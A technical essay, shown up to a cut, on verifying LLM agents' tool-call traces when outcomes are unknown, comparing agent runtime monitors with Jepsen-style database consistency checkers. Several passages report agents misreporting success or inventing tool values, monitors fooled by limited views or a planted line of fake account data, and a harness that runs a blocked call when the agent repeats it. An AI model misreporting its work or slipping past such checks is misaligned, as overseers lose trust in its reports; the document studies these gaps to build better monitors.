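Most of these agents probably weren't hiding anything. Li's published rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only a success reply, and a late request may commit after the agent has filed its report. The omission is harder to excuse after a late commit, because the agent has seen a timeout and could have listed that write as uncertain.

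There is also a more general reason to distrust the report. An agent writes it from the replies it has received, and a complete trace already contains those replies. Let *T* be the trace, *R* the report and *s* the outcome state of the refund. If the agent learned about the refund only through the calls in the trace, then:

*P*(*R* | *T*, *s* = committed) = *P*(*R* | *T*, *s* = absent)

The agent's report is equally likely in both cases, so it can't help tell them apart. If the agent made a useful read-back, the trace contains the result, and a checker can use it directly. The report adds information only where the trace is incomplete, for instance because the harness shortened a long reply before storing it.

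The agent's report can also be less accurate than the trace, which at least preserves the reply that the agent misread. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents claimed success after commands that had skipped their action, and the models that Sethi and colleagues studied stated values that the tool had never returned.

An agent's statement that it is unsure about a call is more useful than its claim that the call succeeded. If the shop's agent lists the first refund request as uncertain, someone knows to check that call with the payment service. But agents leave the list of uncertain calls empty so often that a checker shouldn't treat an unlisted call as settled.

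## How an unknown outcome changes the verdict on a trace

If the agent's closing report doesn't show what happened to the refund, a checker has to work from the trace. The shop's rule is "exactly one refund, then the email", where "refund" could mean a call the agent issued, a success reply it received, or an effect the payment service committed. The same formula can produce a different verdict under each meaning.

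### Three readings of "refund"

Let *r* stand for a refund and *e* for the email. Three simple rules about them are:

- **At most one refund:** ¬F(*r* ∧ X F *r*). X means "at the next step", so the formula forbids a refund that has another refund anywhere after it.
- **No email before a refund:** ¬*e* W *r*. W is the "weak until" operator. No email may occur until a refund has, and if there is never a refund, there may never be an email.
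- **A refund eventually happens:** F *r*.

For now, assume that a success reply means the service carried out that request once, before it replied, and that nobody else issues refunds on this order. The timed-out request in step 1 may be absent, committed or late. The refund trace then gets these verdicts:

| Rule | Over calls | Over success replies | Over effects, no key | Over effects, one valid key on both attempts |
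|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one refund | False | True | Unknown | True |
| No email before a refund | True | True | True | True |
| A refund eventually happens | True | True | True | True |

In the first row, the customer received either 40 dollars or 80, but neither the verdict over calls nor the verdict over success replies depends on which. With a valid idempotency key, the customer can only have received 40 dollars, but the verdict over calls is still false, so a checker that counts calls would flag a harmless retry.

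The other two rules hold under every reading because step 2 provides a refund before the email. Suppose instead that the agent had skipped step 2 and emailed the customer straight after the timeout:

| Rule | Over calls | Over success replies | Over effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one refund | True | True | True |
| No email before a refund | True | False | Unknown |
| A refund eventually happens | True | False | Unknown |

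Judged by its calls, this trace looks perfect, with one refund request followed by one email. But the customer may have received an email about money that never arrived. A key wouldn't change the verdicts based on effects, since the agent made only one attempt. A checker that counts calls therefore scores this trace higher than the original one, in which the customer was at least certain to get the money.

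Some rules don't need the third reading. For example, the rule "The agent must not request a refund before it has looked up the order" concerns what the agent tried to do, so the trace shows whether the agent followed it, regardless of what the payment service did.

### A verdict over every compatible history

A *compatible history* is a sequence of effects that could have produced the recorded trace. It includes effects that commit after the last recorded step, since a late refund still costs the shop 40 dollars. Let *C*(*T*) be the set of histories compatible with trace *T*. The verdict on a property *φ* over effects is:

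- **true** if every history in *C*(*T*) satisfies *φ*
- **false** if no history in *C*(*T*) satisfies *φ*
- **unknown** if some histories satisfy it and others don't.

For the refund trace, "this order gets no refund" is false, because step 2 produces a refund in every compatible history. "At most one refund" is unknown. If *C*(*T*) is empty, the first two conditions both hold trivially, and the checker should report that its assumptions contradict the trace.

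A better checker could not resolve the unknown verdict, because the trace lacks the information needed to decide. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general condition, which is that a monitor with a limited view of events can answer a question exactly if and only if any two event sequences with the same view have the same answer. One refund and two refunds can leave the same trace but require different answers, so no exact true-or-false checker for this property can exist.

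Ferrando shows the same loss of information in an experiment. An agent had to get approval for an incident before sending a report on it. When the monitor's view left out the incident's identifier, approval for incident A followed by a report on B looked the same as approval and a report for A, and the monitor allowed one of six unsafe reports. When a different view left out the approvals, the monitor blocked both safe reports.

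*C*(*T*) depends on what the checker assumes about the service. If "success" might mean only that the request is in a queue, *C*(*T*) also includes histories in which step 2 never paid the refund, and "a refund eventually happens" changes from true to unknown. If the service might deliver one request twice, "at most one refund" is unknown even for a trace with a single refund call and a success reply. A checker should therefore report its assumptions with any verdict about effects.

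Further evidence removes histories from the set, so it can settle an unknown verdict but can't change a definite one, as long as the assumptions hold and the evidence is accurate.

### A late commit also makes the order uncertain

When an acknowledgement is lost, the checker is unsure only whether the effect happened. If the call might commit late, the checker also doesn't know when the effect happened relative to the later steps. The refund trace has four compatible histories under the assumptions above. The second rule in the table, "no refund after the email", might matter if the email states the total the shop has paid back.

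| Order of effects | At most one refund | No refund after the email |
|---|---|---|
| Retry, email | True | True |
| First refund, retry, email | False | True |
| Retry, first refund, email | False | True |
| Retry, email, first refund | False | False |

Both verdicts are unknown. If a query with no lag had shown one refund just before the email, it would have ruled out the two middle rows, but both verdicts would remain unknown because the first request may have vanished or may still be waiting. If the query had shown two refunds, only the middle rows would remain, so the first rule would be false and the second true.

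Suppose *n* recorded events follow one ambiguous call, and their effects occurred in a known order. The ambiguous effect may be absent, or it may fall before the first event, between two consecutive events or after the last. That gives *n* + 1 possible positions plus absence, so there are up to *n* + 2 histories. If the service never commits late, only two are possible, and a known limit on the delay rules out the later positions. If the rule ignores which request produced which payment, the two middle rows of the table are the same history.

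The number of possible histories grows quickly with more ambiguous calls. If two ambiguous calls come before the *n* events, there is one history in which neither takes effect and 2(*n* + 1) in which exactly one does. There are (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) in which both do, because the first has *n* + 1 possible places and the second then has *n* + 2. The total is *n*² + 5*n* + 5. With ten later events, one ambiguous call gives up to 12 histories and two give up to 155. A practical checker therefore needs a method that avoids listing them all, which a later section discusses.

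### Prohibitions and obligations need different evidence

A simpler approach is to decide, for each timeout, whether to treat the effect as having happened, based on the rule being checked. The checker has to count every effect that may have happened to confirm that an agent obeyed a prohibition, but it can count only effects that certainly happened to confirm that the agent met an obligation.

Let *m* be the smallest number of refunds in any compatible history and *M* the largest. For the refund trace, *m* = 1 and *M* = 2.

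| Rule | True if | False if | Refund trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one refund | *M* ≤ 1 | *m* ≥ 2 | Unknown |
| At least one refund | *m* ≥ 1 | *M* = 0 | True |
| Exactly one refund | *m* = *M* = 1 | *m* ≥ 2 or *M* = 0 | Unknown |

"No email before a refund" needs both kinds of evidence, because it prohibits one effect until another has occurred. Suppose the refund request times out, the agent emails the customer anyway, and the email request times out too. A checker could treat the two timeouts in three ways:

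| Treatment | Email | Refund | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every timeout took effect | Sent | Paid | Yes |
| No timeout took effect | Not sent | Not paid | Yes |
| Count the email if it may have happened, and the refund only if it must have | Sent | Not paid | No |

The agent complies with the rule under both uniform treatments. But the email may have gone out while the refund request was lost, which would break the rule. Only the third treatment includes this possible history, and its verdict is unknown because the refund may also have gone through.

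Logicians call the underlying idea *polarity*. In ¬*e* W *r*, the email appears under a negation and the refund does not. An extra email can only make the formula harder to satisfy, while an extra refund can only make it easier. To establish that a formula is true, the checker reads each negated event as "may have happened" and each other event as "must have happened". To establish that it is false, the checker swaps the two. If neither attempt succeeds, the verdict is unknown. (A double negation cancels out, and in "if *e*, then *r*" the event *e* counts as negated.)

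This shortcut never returns a wrong definite verdict, but it can return "unknown" when checking the full set of histories would give a definite one. In the example of the two refund requests with one valid key, either the original or the retry made the refund, and the trace doesn't show which. If the checker considers each request separately, each may or may not have made a refund, so the total appears to be between 0 and 2. But every history compatible with the trace contains exactly one refund. To establish that total, the checker has to apply the key's guarantee to both requests together.

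### Checkers that count calls and replies

Most predicates in AgentLTL use the first reading. `Called` and `CalledN` match calls by tool name, `CalledWith` also matches arguments, and `Before` compares the positions of the first calls to two tools. `CalledWithResult` checks the reply. No built-in predicate refers to an effect, and a user-defined one receives only the trace, a position in it and some statistics about the run. AgentLTL's verdicts are therefore subject to every gap between reply and effect described in earlier sections.

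Elkoussy and Perez treat the trace as "fixed and fully observable" during evaluation, which makes the verdicts deterministic. This assumption holds for the record of calls, but that record doesn't include the payment service's effects.

The difference affects AgentLTL's compliance score, which is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. Suppose the shop has two rules, that the first refund call must come before the first email call and that there must be exactly one refund call. Elkoussy and Perez give both kinds of rule a weight of 3, so the original refund trace, which breaks the second rule, scores 0.5. It gets that score whether the customer received 40 dollars or 80, and even if an idempotency key made the retry harmless. The trace in which the agent emails the customer straight after the timeout scores 1.

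Elkoussy and Perez also use the score as a training reward. In an environment with timeouts, these two rules would reward an agent for continuing as if the refund had worked. Adding a third rule of equal weight that requires a success reply to the refund would give both traces a score of about 0.67. Their benchmark avoids the problem because its tools are simple arithmetic functions with no side effects. They leave open whether the results carry over to environments with partial failures. They also warn that blocking a call that has already had a side effect, or stopping a run midway, can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

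AgentLTL can also check each call before it runs, so a limit of one refund call would block step 2. But in the "block-and-warn" setting, if the model immediately repeats the blocked call, the harness treats the repeat as a deliberate override and runs it, so the customer could still be paid twice.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs from three agent safety benchmarks. Their basic rules have the form G(risky → O approved), which requires every risky event to have an approval at the same step or an earlier one. They identified both risky events and approvals from the names of the tools the agent called.

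This choice is right for the risky action by the polarity test, because a deletion may have happened whatever the reply was, but it is wrong for the approval. In one recorded run, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`, which satisfies the rule. The run would still satisfy it if the confirmation had timed out or been refused.

This choice probably changed few of their results, because approval calls were rare. Only 6 of the 483 attack chains in the STAC benchmark contained one, and none of the 6,899 runs in the AgentDojo benchmark did. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 29.3% of benign runs, mostly by recognising risky types of tool. The choice would matter more in the richer benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues recommend, where approvals would be common.

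Running several monitors doesn't help with this problem, because an event missing from the log they share would be missing for all of them. Kekatos and colleagues ran their own reference monitor, the established monitor MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly and an independent program called DejaVu, and all four fired on the same 347 STAC chains. The researchers note that agreement between their monitor and MonPoly tests the implementation and not the specification, because both used the same log.

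Their more detailed rules do use replies. One permits a bank transfer only to a payee who has appeared in earlier account data. A single planted line formatted as account data defeated the first version of this rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had issued, and the planted lines stopped working. The rule still depends on that response being correct, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect against a compromised lookup tool. An uncompromised tool could also cause a wrong verdict if it silently ignored a filter and returned payees from the wrong account.

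Kekatos and colleagues propose that future traces record twelve fields for each event, including the state before and after the call. They expect the harness to have all twelve when it makes the call. But after a timeout, the harness has no information about the later state, and if the request is still in a queue, that state doesn't exist yet. Querying the service to fill the field would reintroduce the visibility lag, so the field needs to allow the value "unknown".

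### Checkers that query or simulate the state

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose trace comes closer to recording effects. Each event in the trace contains the tool, its input, its output and selected facts about the tool's state just before the call. One rule permits a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the checker looks up how the customer paid. An earlier refund with an unknown outcome doesn't affect this rule, because a refund doesn't change the original payment method.

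A rule against second refunds is harder. Suppose the payment tool's developer provides a query for the number of refunds on an order, and Agent-C permits a refund only if that number is zero. The table compares this gate with two simpler ones when the agent tries to repeat the refund in step 2. It assumes that reads have no lag, and each cell gives the gate's decision and the total the customer finally receives.

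| Condition for allowing the retry | First request vanished | Only its reply was lost | First request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier refund call | Blocked, 0 dollars | Blocked, 40 dollars | Blocked, 40 dollars |
| No earlier success reply | Allowed, 40 dollars | Allowed, 80 dollars | Allowed, 80 dollars |
| No refund in the current state | Allowed, 40 dollars | Blocked, 40 dollars | Allowed, 80 dollars |

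The state query fails only in the last column, because a read can't show a late commit in advance.

Kamath and colleagues explicitly assume that the tool state is globally consistent and that no other process modifies it, which excludes this case. In their formal model, running a tool returns its output and the new state in a single step, and nothing else changes the state. A late commit changes it between calls. Their soundness theorem shows that any call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant with the rules. This still holds in the bottom right cell because the state contained no refund when the checker read it.

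In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4% to 100%. This result covers traces and the state recorded in them, and it extends to what happens in an outside service only as far as those two assumptions hold there.

Agent-C's formulas can require a future call but can't refer to its reply. If a rule uses the `After` predicate to require an email call after each refund, a failed email would satisfy it. The `Before` predicate can refer to earlier replies, so the shop could forbid the email until a refund has returned "success". If the rule instead required only that the refund's reply wasn't "refund declined", a timeout would satisfy it.

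*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks effects before they happen. The system applies each proposed call to a copy of its world model, checks the rules there, and keeps the change only if the rules permit the call. In the study the world was itself a simulation, so a permitted effect always happened as predicted.

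A single model of the world can't represent both what may have happened and what must have happened, so if a call to an outside payment service timed out, the system would have to either keep the refund in the model or remove it. If it kept the refund, it would be treating the payment as certain, and the agent might email a customer who has received nothing. Removing the refund would mean treating the payment as impossible, and the agent might pay again.

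The system built by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues has four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The two "presumably" verdicts mark judgements made by a heuristic, such as a list of suspicious words, not unknown call outcomes. The researchers argue that later events never revise a verdict, because each rule concerns only the past or the current state. But this depends on knowing the past. If a later query shows that a refund had committed before the email was sent, the verdict on the email can change, even though the rule concerns only earlier events. The researchers' claims don't cover such cases, because they exclude changes in the world that the system's event layer can't observe.

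Their tests also found effects that a rule missed because the agent had used a different tool. Three tools could place a protected record in a forbidden location without passing the relevant check, until the researchers repaired them. Similarly, a rule about `refund` calls would miss 40 dollars paid through a general "adjust balance" tool.

### Separating attempts from completed effects

Ferrando's AgenticRV framework distinguishes an attempt from a completed effect. It creates one event when it pauses a call pending a decision and another when the tool returns. In the main experiment, an agent may repair a live system only after a recent approval and a recent checkpoint. The repair counts as soon as the agent attempts it, but the approval and checkpoint count only after they complete successfully.

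This matches the polarity test, although Ferrando introduces the distinction for blocked calls, not lost replies. A blocked attempt belongs in the audit record but has no effect, so it shouldn't make every later request look like a violation. The rule, together with a second monitor that examined the content of reports, blocked all 6 unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando checked this against an effect ledger.

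A "completed" event depends on the tool's reply, which can be false. If the checkpoint tool returns success without saving anything, the repair goes ahead with no checkpoint to return to. Timeouts can also make an approval seem more recent than it is. An approval is valid for six steps, and a successful call adds two, one for the attempt and one for the completion, while a call that times out adds only the first. Ferrando warns about the same distortion when a filter removes events.

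Ferrando also proves that a gate of this kind can keep every sequence of completed effects within a safety rule. One condition of the proof is that the gate checks each request against the actual effects so far, which it can't do after the timeout in step 1. Ferrando notes that rejecting ambiguous requests can prevent unsafe actions but may also block safe ones, and that it doesn't recover the missing information.

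AgenticRV accepts "inconclusive" as a verdict, and whoever deploys it chooses whether that verdict allows or blocks the call. But the timeouts Ferrando discusses occur when a monitor misses its own deadline. To handle a refund tool that receives no reply, the shop would have to supply a monitor that returns "inconclusive" in that case.

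## How database consistency checkers treat operations of unknown outcome

Database testers dealt with unanswered requests long before language-model agents existed. They deliberately break a database's network while sending it operations, so timeouts are routine. A checker that misclassifies a timeout will report faults that the database doesn't have. Jepsen, the project that found acknowledged messages missing in NATS and Bufstream, uses a log format that distinguishes unknown outcomes from failures.

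### Three ways for an operation to end

In a Jepsen test, several client processes send operations to a database while another process injects faults. The log of the test is a *history*. An `invoke` entry marks the start of each operation, and a second entry records how it ended. Jepsen defines three endings:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ok` | The operation took effect. |
| `fail` | The operation had no effect. |
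| `info` | The operation may or may not have taken effect. |

The Model Context Protocol's error flag has room only for the first two.

A write that times out ends in `info`. Its process counts as crashed and never sends another operation, so the test continues with a new process. In a five-client test of etcd, a database that other services use to coordinate, process 3 timed out and process 8 continued its work. Kyle Kingsbury, who created Jepsen and wrote that test, lets a timed-out read end in `fail`, because a read changes nothing and the checker can assume that it never happened.

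### What goes wrong if a timeout counts as a failure

A *register* is an object that holds one value, which clients can read or overwrite. Suppose a register starts at 0. One client's write of 2 times out, and another client then reads 2:

```
process 0   invoke   write 2
process 0   info     write 2   (timed out)
process 1   invoke   read
process 1   ok       read 2
```

If the test logged the timeout as `fail`, the checker would treat the value read from the register as one that was never written and wrongly report a database bug. If the test logged the timeout as `ok` and the read returned 0, the checker would wrongly report a lost write.

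| Entry for the timeout | Later read returns 2 | Later read returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| `fail` | False alarm | Accepted |
| `ok` | Accepted | False alarm |
| `info` | Accepted | Accepted |

A checker can still find errors in a history that contains an `info` entry. A read of 7 is an error, since no client wrote 7. A read of 2 followed by a read of 0 is also an error, because the first read shows that the write took effect and nobody has written 0 since. A read of 0 followed by a read of 2 is acceptable, because the write may have committed late.

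The pattern that causes the false alarm can also indicate a real bug. In a nightly Jepsen test of CockroachDB, one read of a key returned 1 and another, a second later, returned 4, although every attempt to write 4 in between had been reported as failed. The database's developer, Cockroach Labs, concluded that one of those writes must have succeeded and treated this as a real inconsistency. An agent's trace can show the same pattern when a refund is reported as failed but appears in a later list of refunds. To interpret the trace, a reader has to know whether the payment service reported the failure or the tool turned a timeout into an error.

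### Linearizability and operations without a reply

These checkers usually test for *linearizability*, which Herlihy and Wing defined in *Linearizability* (1990). It requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its invocation and its reply. Overlapping operations may take effect in either order, but if one ended before another began, it must come first.

An invocation without a reply is *pending*. Herlihy and Wing's definition covers pending invocations by letting the checker extend the history. A history *H* is linearizable if appending zero or more replies to it gives a history *H*′ that meets two conditions:

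- **L1:** After the removal of any invocations that are still pending, *H*′ is equivalent to a legal sequential history *S*. "Sequential" means that operations happen one at a time, and "equivalent" means that each process performs the same operations in the same order with the same results.
- **L2:** *S* preserves the order of operations that didn't overlap.

For each pending invocation, the checker can therefore either complete the operation, assuming it took effect but the caller hasn't received the response, or drop it, assuming it has had no effect so far.

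The rule applies to the register history as follows:

1. The write of 2 is pending, because `info` is not a reply. The read is complete.
2. The checker first drops the write. This leaves a single read that returns 2 from a register containing 0, which is not legal.
3. The checker then completes the write by appending a reply at the end of the history. The write now overlaps with the read, so L2 allows either order.
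4. With the read first, the read should have returned 0, so this order is not legal.
5. With the write first, the read correctly returns 2. One legal order is enough, so the history is linearizable.

If the read had returned 0, the checker would have succeeded at step 2.

Herlihy and Wing's printed formula for L2 mistakenly applied the ordering rule only to operations that had replies in the original history, and many later publications left the slip uncorrected. Suppose a client reads 1 from a register containing 0, and another client then starts a write of 1 that never gets a reply. Under the printed formula, the checker could wrongly place the write before the read. *Linearizability: A Typo* (Sela, Herlihy and Petrank, 2021) corrected this by applying the rule to the extended history *H*′. Likewise, if an agent's list of refunds already showed a payment before step 1, the timed-out request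 in step 1 can't have produced it.

### The cost of an operation that never ends

The checker appends the missing reply at the end of the history, so a timed-out write overlaps with every operation that starts after it. Aphyr notes that such an operation could take effect "even years into the future". The checker has to consider every point in the history where the write could have taken effect, and the possibility that it never did.

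*Fixed Parameter Tractable Linearizability Monitoring* (Lee and Mathur, 2025) explains that Gibbons and Korach proved in 1997 that deciding whether a register's history is linearizable is, in general, NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every history, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The problem becomes easier if clients write each value at most once, because each value read then identifies the write that produced it. A pending write must have happened if a client read its value, and otherwise the checker can safely drop it. Checking then takes time polynomial in the length of the history.

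Gibbons and Korach also showed that a checker can handle a register history of *n* operations by *k* processes in time proportional to at most 2ᵏ × *n*. Each timeout in a Jepsen test retires one process and introduces another, so each timeout raises *k* by one. With five clients and no timeouts, 2ᵏ is 32. After 20 timeouts, the history contains 25 processes and 2ᵏ is about 33.6 million. Many histories need far less work than this limit, but it explains why Aphyr advises test authors to record a definite `ok` or `fail` whenever they can justify one.

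Lee and Mathur extended the result to other kinds of object. For a class they call order-oblivious, the state depends on which operations happened and hardly at all on their order. A running total of refunds is an example. The factor 2ᵏ remains, so checking these objects also takes a lot of computation when many requests go unanswered.

### How Knossos searches

Knossos is Jepsen's linearizability checker. Its user supplies the history and a small program that models the object, such as a register. Knossos then explores *worlds*, each of which consists of one possible order of the operations so far, the state they lead to, and the operations still pending.

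Knossos saves work in two main ways. It stops as soon as one world accounts for the whole history, since a single legal order is enough. It also records the worlds it has visited, and if two have the same current state and pending operations, it explores only one, because nothing else affects what can happen next. According to Aphyr, an early version running on a 24-core machine could check histories of 150 to 200 entries from five processes in minutes instead of days. Jepsen's *Knossos*, the guide to the current program, recommends running two search methods in parallel.

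Knossos rejects a history only after eliminating every world. In Aphyr's test of etcd, a client successfully changed a register from 1 to 4, and a later read returned 1. Knossos found 12,929 worlds that fitted the history up to that read. The register contained 4 in all of them, so no assumption about the timed-out operations could explain the read. It returned 1 because an etcd server answered reads from its own copy whenever its local state marked it as leader, even when that copy was out of date.

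### How Porcupine splits the history

Horn and Kroening (2015), in *Faster linearizability checking via P-compositionality*, reduce the checking time by dividing a history into parts that can't affect one another. If clients add and remove items in a set, for example, operations on item 7 don't affect those on item 12, so the checker can examine each item's operations separately. The whole history is linearizable exactly when every part is. In the worst case, a checker must consider on the order of *N*! possibilities for a history of *N* operations, so many short histories take much less time to check than one long one. An operation that returns the size of the set prevents this split, because its result depends on every item. Similarly, a checker could examine refunds on different orders separately, unless a rule limits the shop's total refunds for the day.

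The Go library Porcupine (2026) implements this method. According to its documentation, it runs at 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of Knossos on Jepsen's test data, and can run millions of times as fast when a history splits well.

Horn and Kroening consider only complete histories, in which every operation has a reply. They justify this by assuming that the system never deadlocks, so every operation can finish. That assumption is reasonable for a data structure inside one program, but a shop can't wait indefinitely for a payment provider to answer.

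Porcupine's input format also requires a call and a return for each operation. A tester can represent a timed-out write by placing its return after everything else. If the write never happened, the checker can order it after every read, which for a register has the same result as dropping it. This doesn't work for a refund, because a refund ordered last still costs the shop 40 dollars. Porcupine's nondeterministic models can handle this case because they return a set of possible next states, so the tester can list both "paid" and "not paid" after the timeout.

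Knossos returns "unknown" when it can't finish the analysis, for instance because it has run out of memory, and Porcupine returns it when a time limit expires. Neither returns it merely because the history contains an operation of uncertain outcome (an `info` entry). Porcupine's documentation says users can count "unknown" as a pass, because the search found no violation in the time available.

### Specifications with several allowed outcomes

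A tester can also write the uncertainty into the description of each operation. Microsoft's *Indefinite Failures*, a guide to the testing library Accordant, does this with a function called `Expect.OneOf`, which lists the acceptable replies and the state that follows each. For a request to create a bank account, the list contains three outcomes:

- The reply is a success, and the account exists with a balance of 0.
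- The request times out, and nothing has changed.
- The request times out, and the account exists with a balance of 0.

After a timeout, the last two outcomes both match, so Accordant keeps both states in a *state profile*. Later replies remove the states they contradict, much as observations do in Zhu and colleagues' controller. If a query for the account "alice" returns a balance of 0, Accordant keeps only the state in which the account exists.

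The service may also have created something whose identifier was in the missing reply. In Microsoft's example, a request to create a job times out, and the specification sets a flag meaning that an unidentified job may exist. The specification can then accept an unfamiliar job in a later list. A refund request that times out before the payment service returns the refund's number needs the same treatment.

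Microsoft's account example handles lost acknowledgements but not late commits. According to the guide, if the query for "alice" returns a 404 ("not found"), the service never created the account, and a later successful deposit of 100 is a bug that no order of events could explain. But the original request to create the account may have been waiting in a queue and taken effect between the query and the deposit. Under Herlihy and Wing's rule, that request is still pending after the 404, so the history is linearizable. Accordant's set of states could represent this if the specification included a state in which the request is still waiting. An agent developer who copied the example unchanged would treat an empty list of refunds as proof that no refund was coming.

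### Anomalies caused by the client library

A checker sees only what the client recorded, so a faulty client can make a sound database look broken. Jepsen's tests of etcd through jetcd, a Java client library, showed three kinds of apparent anomaly:

- In a *lost update*, one client's change disappears because another client overwrites it without having seen it.
- In *circular information flow*, two transactions each appear to have seen the other's changes.
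- In an *aborted read*, a client reads a value from a transaction that supposedly failed.

Jepsen's *jetcd 0.8.2* (2024) traces all three to an improper retry mechanism in the library. The mechanism could submit a transaction several times or make a committed transaction appear to have failed.

Retrying a conditional write can produce an aborted read. Suppose a register contains 1 and a client asks to change it to 2 only if it still contains 1.

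| Step | What happens | Register | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database makes the change, but the reply gets lost. | 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | The library silently sends the request again, and the database finds 2 instead of 1. | 2 | The condition failed |
| 3 | Another client reads the register. | 2 | The value is 2 |

The history contains a failed write of 2 and a successful read of 2. The database handled every request correctly, and its reply in step 2 was accurate. But the library reported the second attempt's reply as the outcome of the whole operation. A correct client would have reported `info`, because its first attempt might have succeeded.

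The same thing could happen with a refund request that applies only if the order has no refund yet. If the first attempt succeeded and a hidden retry followed, the condition would prevent a second payment, but the agent would receive "not refunded" even though the customer has the money. A checker would then find a false failure in the trace and no timeout to indicate that the reply might be wrong.

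### Checking an agent's trace with the same search

In Jepsen's format, the refund trace would look like this:

```
process 0   invoke   refund 40
process 0   info     refund 40   (timed out)
process 1   invoke   refund 40
process 1   ok       refund 40
process 1   invoke   email
process 1   ok       email
```

A linearizability checker with a model of the two services would accept this history, because at least one order of events explains the replies. That result means only that the checker has no evidence against the services. The shop wants a verdict on the agent, and that verdict is "true" only if the rule holds in every compatible history. If one compatible history were enough, as it is for the database checker, "exactly one refund" would pass, because the first request may have been lost.

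The search method is still useful if the checker runs it twice, once to find a compatible history that obeys the rule and once to find one that breaks it. If only the first search succeeds, the verdict is "true", and if only the second does, it is "false". Both succeed for the refund trace, so the verdict is "unknown". The verdict may also be "unknown" if a search runs out of memory before finding anything. The checker should report which reason applies, because more memory might settle a search that ran out, but only more evidence about the refund can settle the refund trace.

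Knossos's method of merging equivalent worlds also avoids listing every history. Two ambiguous refund requests followed by ten other events allow up to 155 histories. For a rule that depends only on the number of refunds, the checker only has to track its position in the trace and whether the service has paid zero, one or two refunds so far. That makes 11 × 3 = 33 worlds. With ten ambiguous requests, there are more than a trillion histories but only 121 worlds. A rule about order may need one more yes-or-no fact in each world, such as whether a refund has followed the email, which at most doubles the number of worlds.

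Agents often make one call at a time, so the computation the search requires is unlikely to be the main obstacle for them. An agent's trace usually contains much less evidence than a Jepsen history.

| | Jepsen test | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of operations | The test author designs them to expose faults. | The agent chooses them to finish its task. |
| Starting state | The test sets it. | The checker may not know it. |
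| Other users | None | Colleagues or other agents may change the same records. |
| Final state | The clients can read it. | Often nobody reads it. |
| Expected behaviour | A program models it exactly. | The checker may have only the tool's documentation. |

In the etcd test, the clients performed a random mix of reads, writes and conditional writes, so they had many chances to observe the effect of an ambiguous write. An agent may make only one read after a timeout, or none. At the end of the test, Jepsen also repaired the network, waited ten seconds and had every client read the register again. Someone checking last month's refund trace can't add a read to it. They could query the payment service now, but a colleague may have changed the order since, and the current total doesn't show whether the refund came before the email.

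Researchers who build their own services can copy more of Jepsen's design. Its earliest tests had each client add different integers to a set and read the whole set at the end. If an integer the database had acknowledged was missing, the database had lost data. Unique markers would also work for agents, such as a separate reference number for each intended refund. The final read would have to return a list that keeps repeats, because a set holds each item only once and would look the same whether the service had paid a refund once or twice.

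The model of the service also has to match how its reads behave. In a linearizable register, a completed write is visible to every read that starts afterwards. If the shop's refund list lags by 120 seconds, a checker that assumes reads are current could report a violation when a success reply is followed by an empty list, even though the payment service worked as documented. To avoid this false alarm, the model would have to let each read return any state from the previous 120 seconds, but an empty list would then rule out fewer histories.

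## Monitors and scores that allow the verdict "unknown"

A Jepsen checker reads a history after the test has ended, whereas a *monitor* checks a trace while the agent is still working, so the agent's next calls can also change the verdict. Many monitors return the same third verdict whether the uncertainty is about future calls or about the outcomes of past ones, although different evidence resolves each.

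### Two reasons for an open verdict

Suppose the shop's refund request times out. The agent then emails the customer and gets an accurate success reply, but it still has to close the support ticket. Two rules now have no verdict. "No email before a refund" has none because nobody knows whether the refund came before the email. "The agent eventually closes the ticket" has none because the agent may still do so.

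| What happens next | Email rule | Ticket rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the ticket. | Unknown | True |
| A delayed reply shows that the refund committed before the email. | True | Unknown |
| The run ends without another call. | Unknown | False |

If the delayed reply had shown a refund after the email, the verdict on the email rule would be false. The email has already gone out, so the agent can no longer change whether it kept that rule. But a query that shows when the refund committed could still settle the verdict.

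Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with traces that haven't ended. Their three-valued version of linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of the operators G, F, X and W, gives a rule one of three verdicts on a finite trace:

- **true** if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the rule
- **false** if every infinite continuation violates it
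- **inconclusive** otherwise.

This has the same form as a verdict over compatible histories, except that the past is fixed and only the future varies. The monitor treats its trace as a complete record of what has happened so far. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, object that a fact missing from the trace may still be true. In their example, a robot inspecting a nuclear site may abandon its mission only if it has detected gamma radiation. If it turns back and the trace contains no gamma reading, a standard monitor reports a violation, although the sensor may have failed. Given a list of effects with no refund on it, the same monitor would return "false" for the email rule.

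*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) points out that many useful rules stay inconclusive even when the past is fully known. "Every refund is eventually followed by an email" has no definite verdict on any finite trace, because a missing email can still arrive and a new refund can still go without one. The rule "at most one refund" can become false during a run but never true.

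A model of the system can settle some of these cases early. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) considers only the continuations that such a model allows. If the harness always closes the ticket at the end of a run, the verdict on the ticket rule is true before the run ends. *Predictive Varanus* also applies ordinary LTL to a finite trace by adding an endless series of empty steps.

That last device would be unsafe for refunds. A refund can go through some time after the agent requests it, possibly after the agent's last call. Earlier calls can still take effect once the run has ended, so empty steps would wrongly rule out a refund that is still waiting in a queue.

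### Truth tables with a third value

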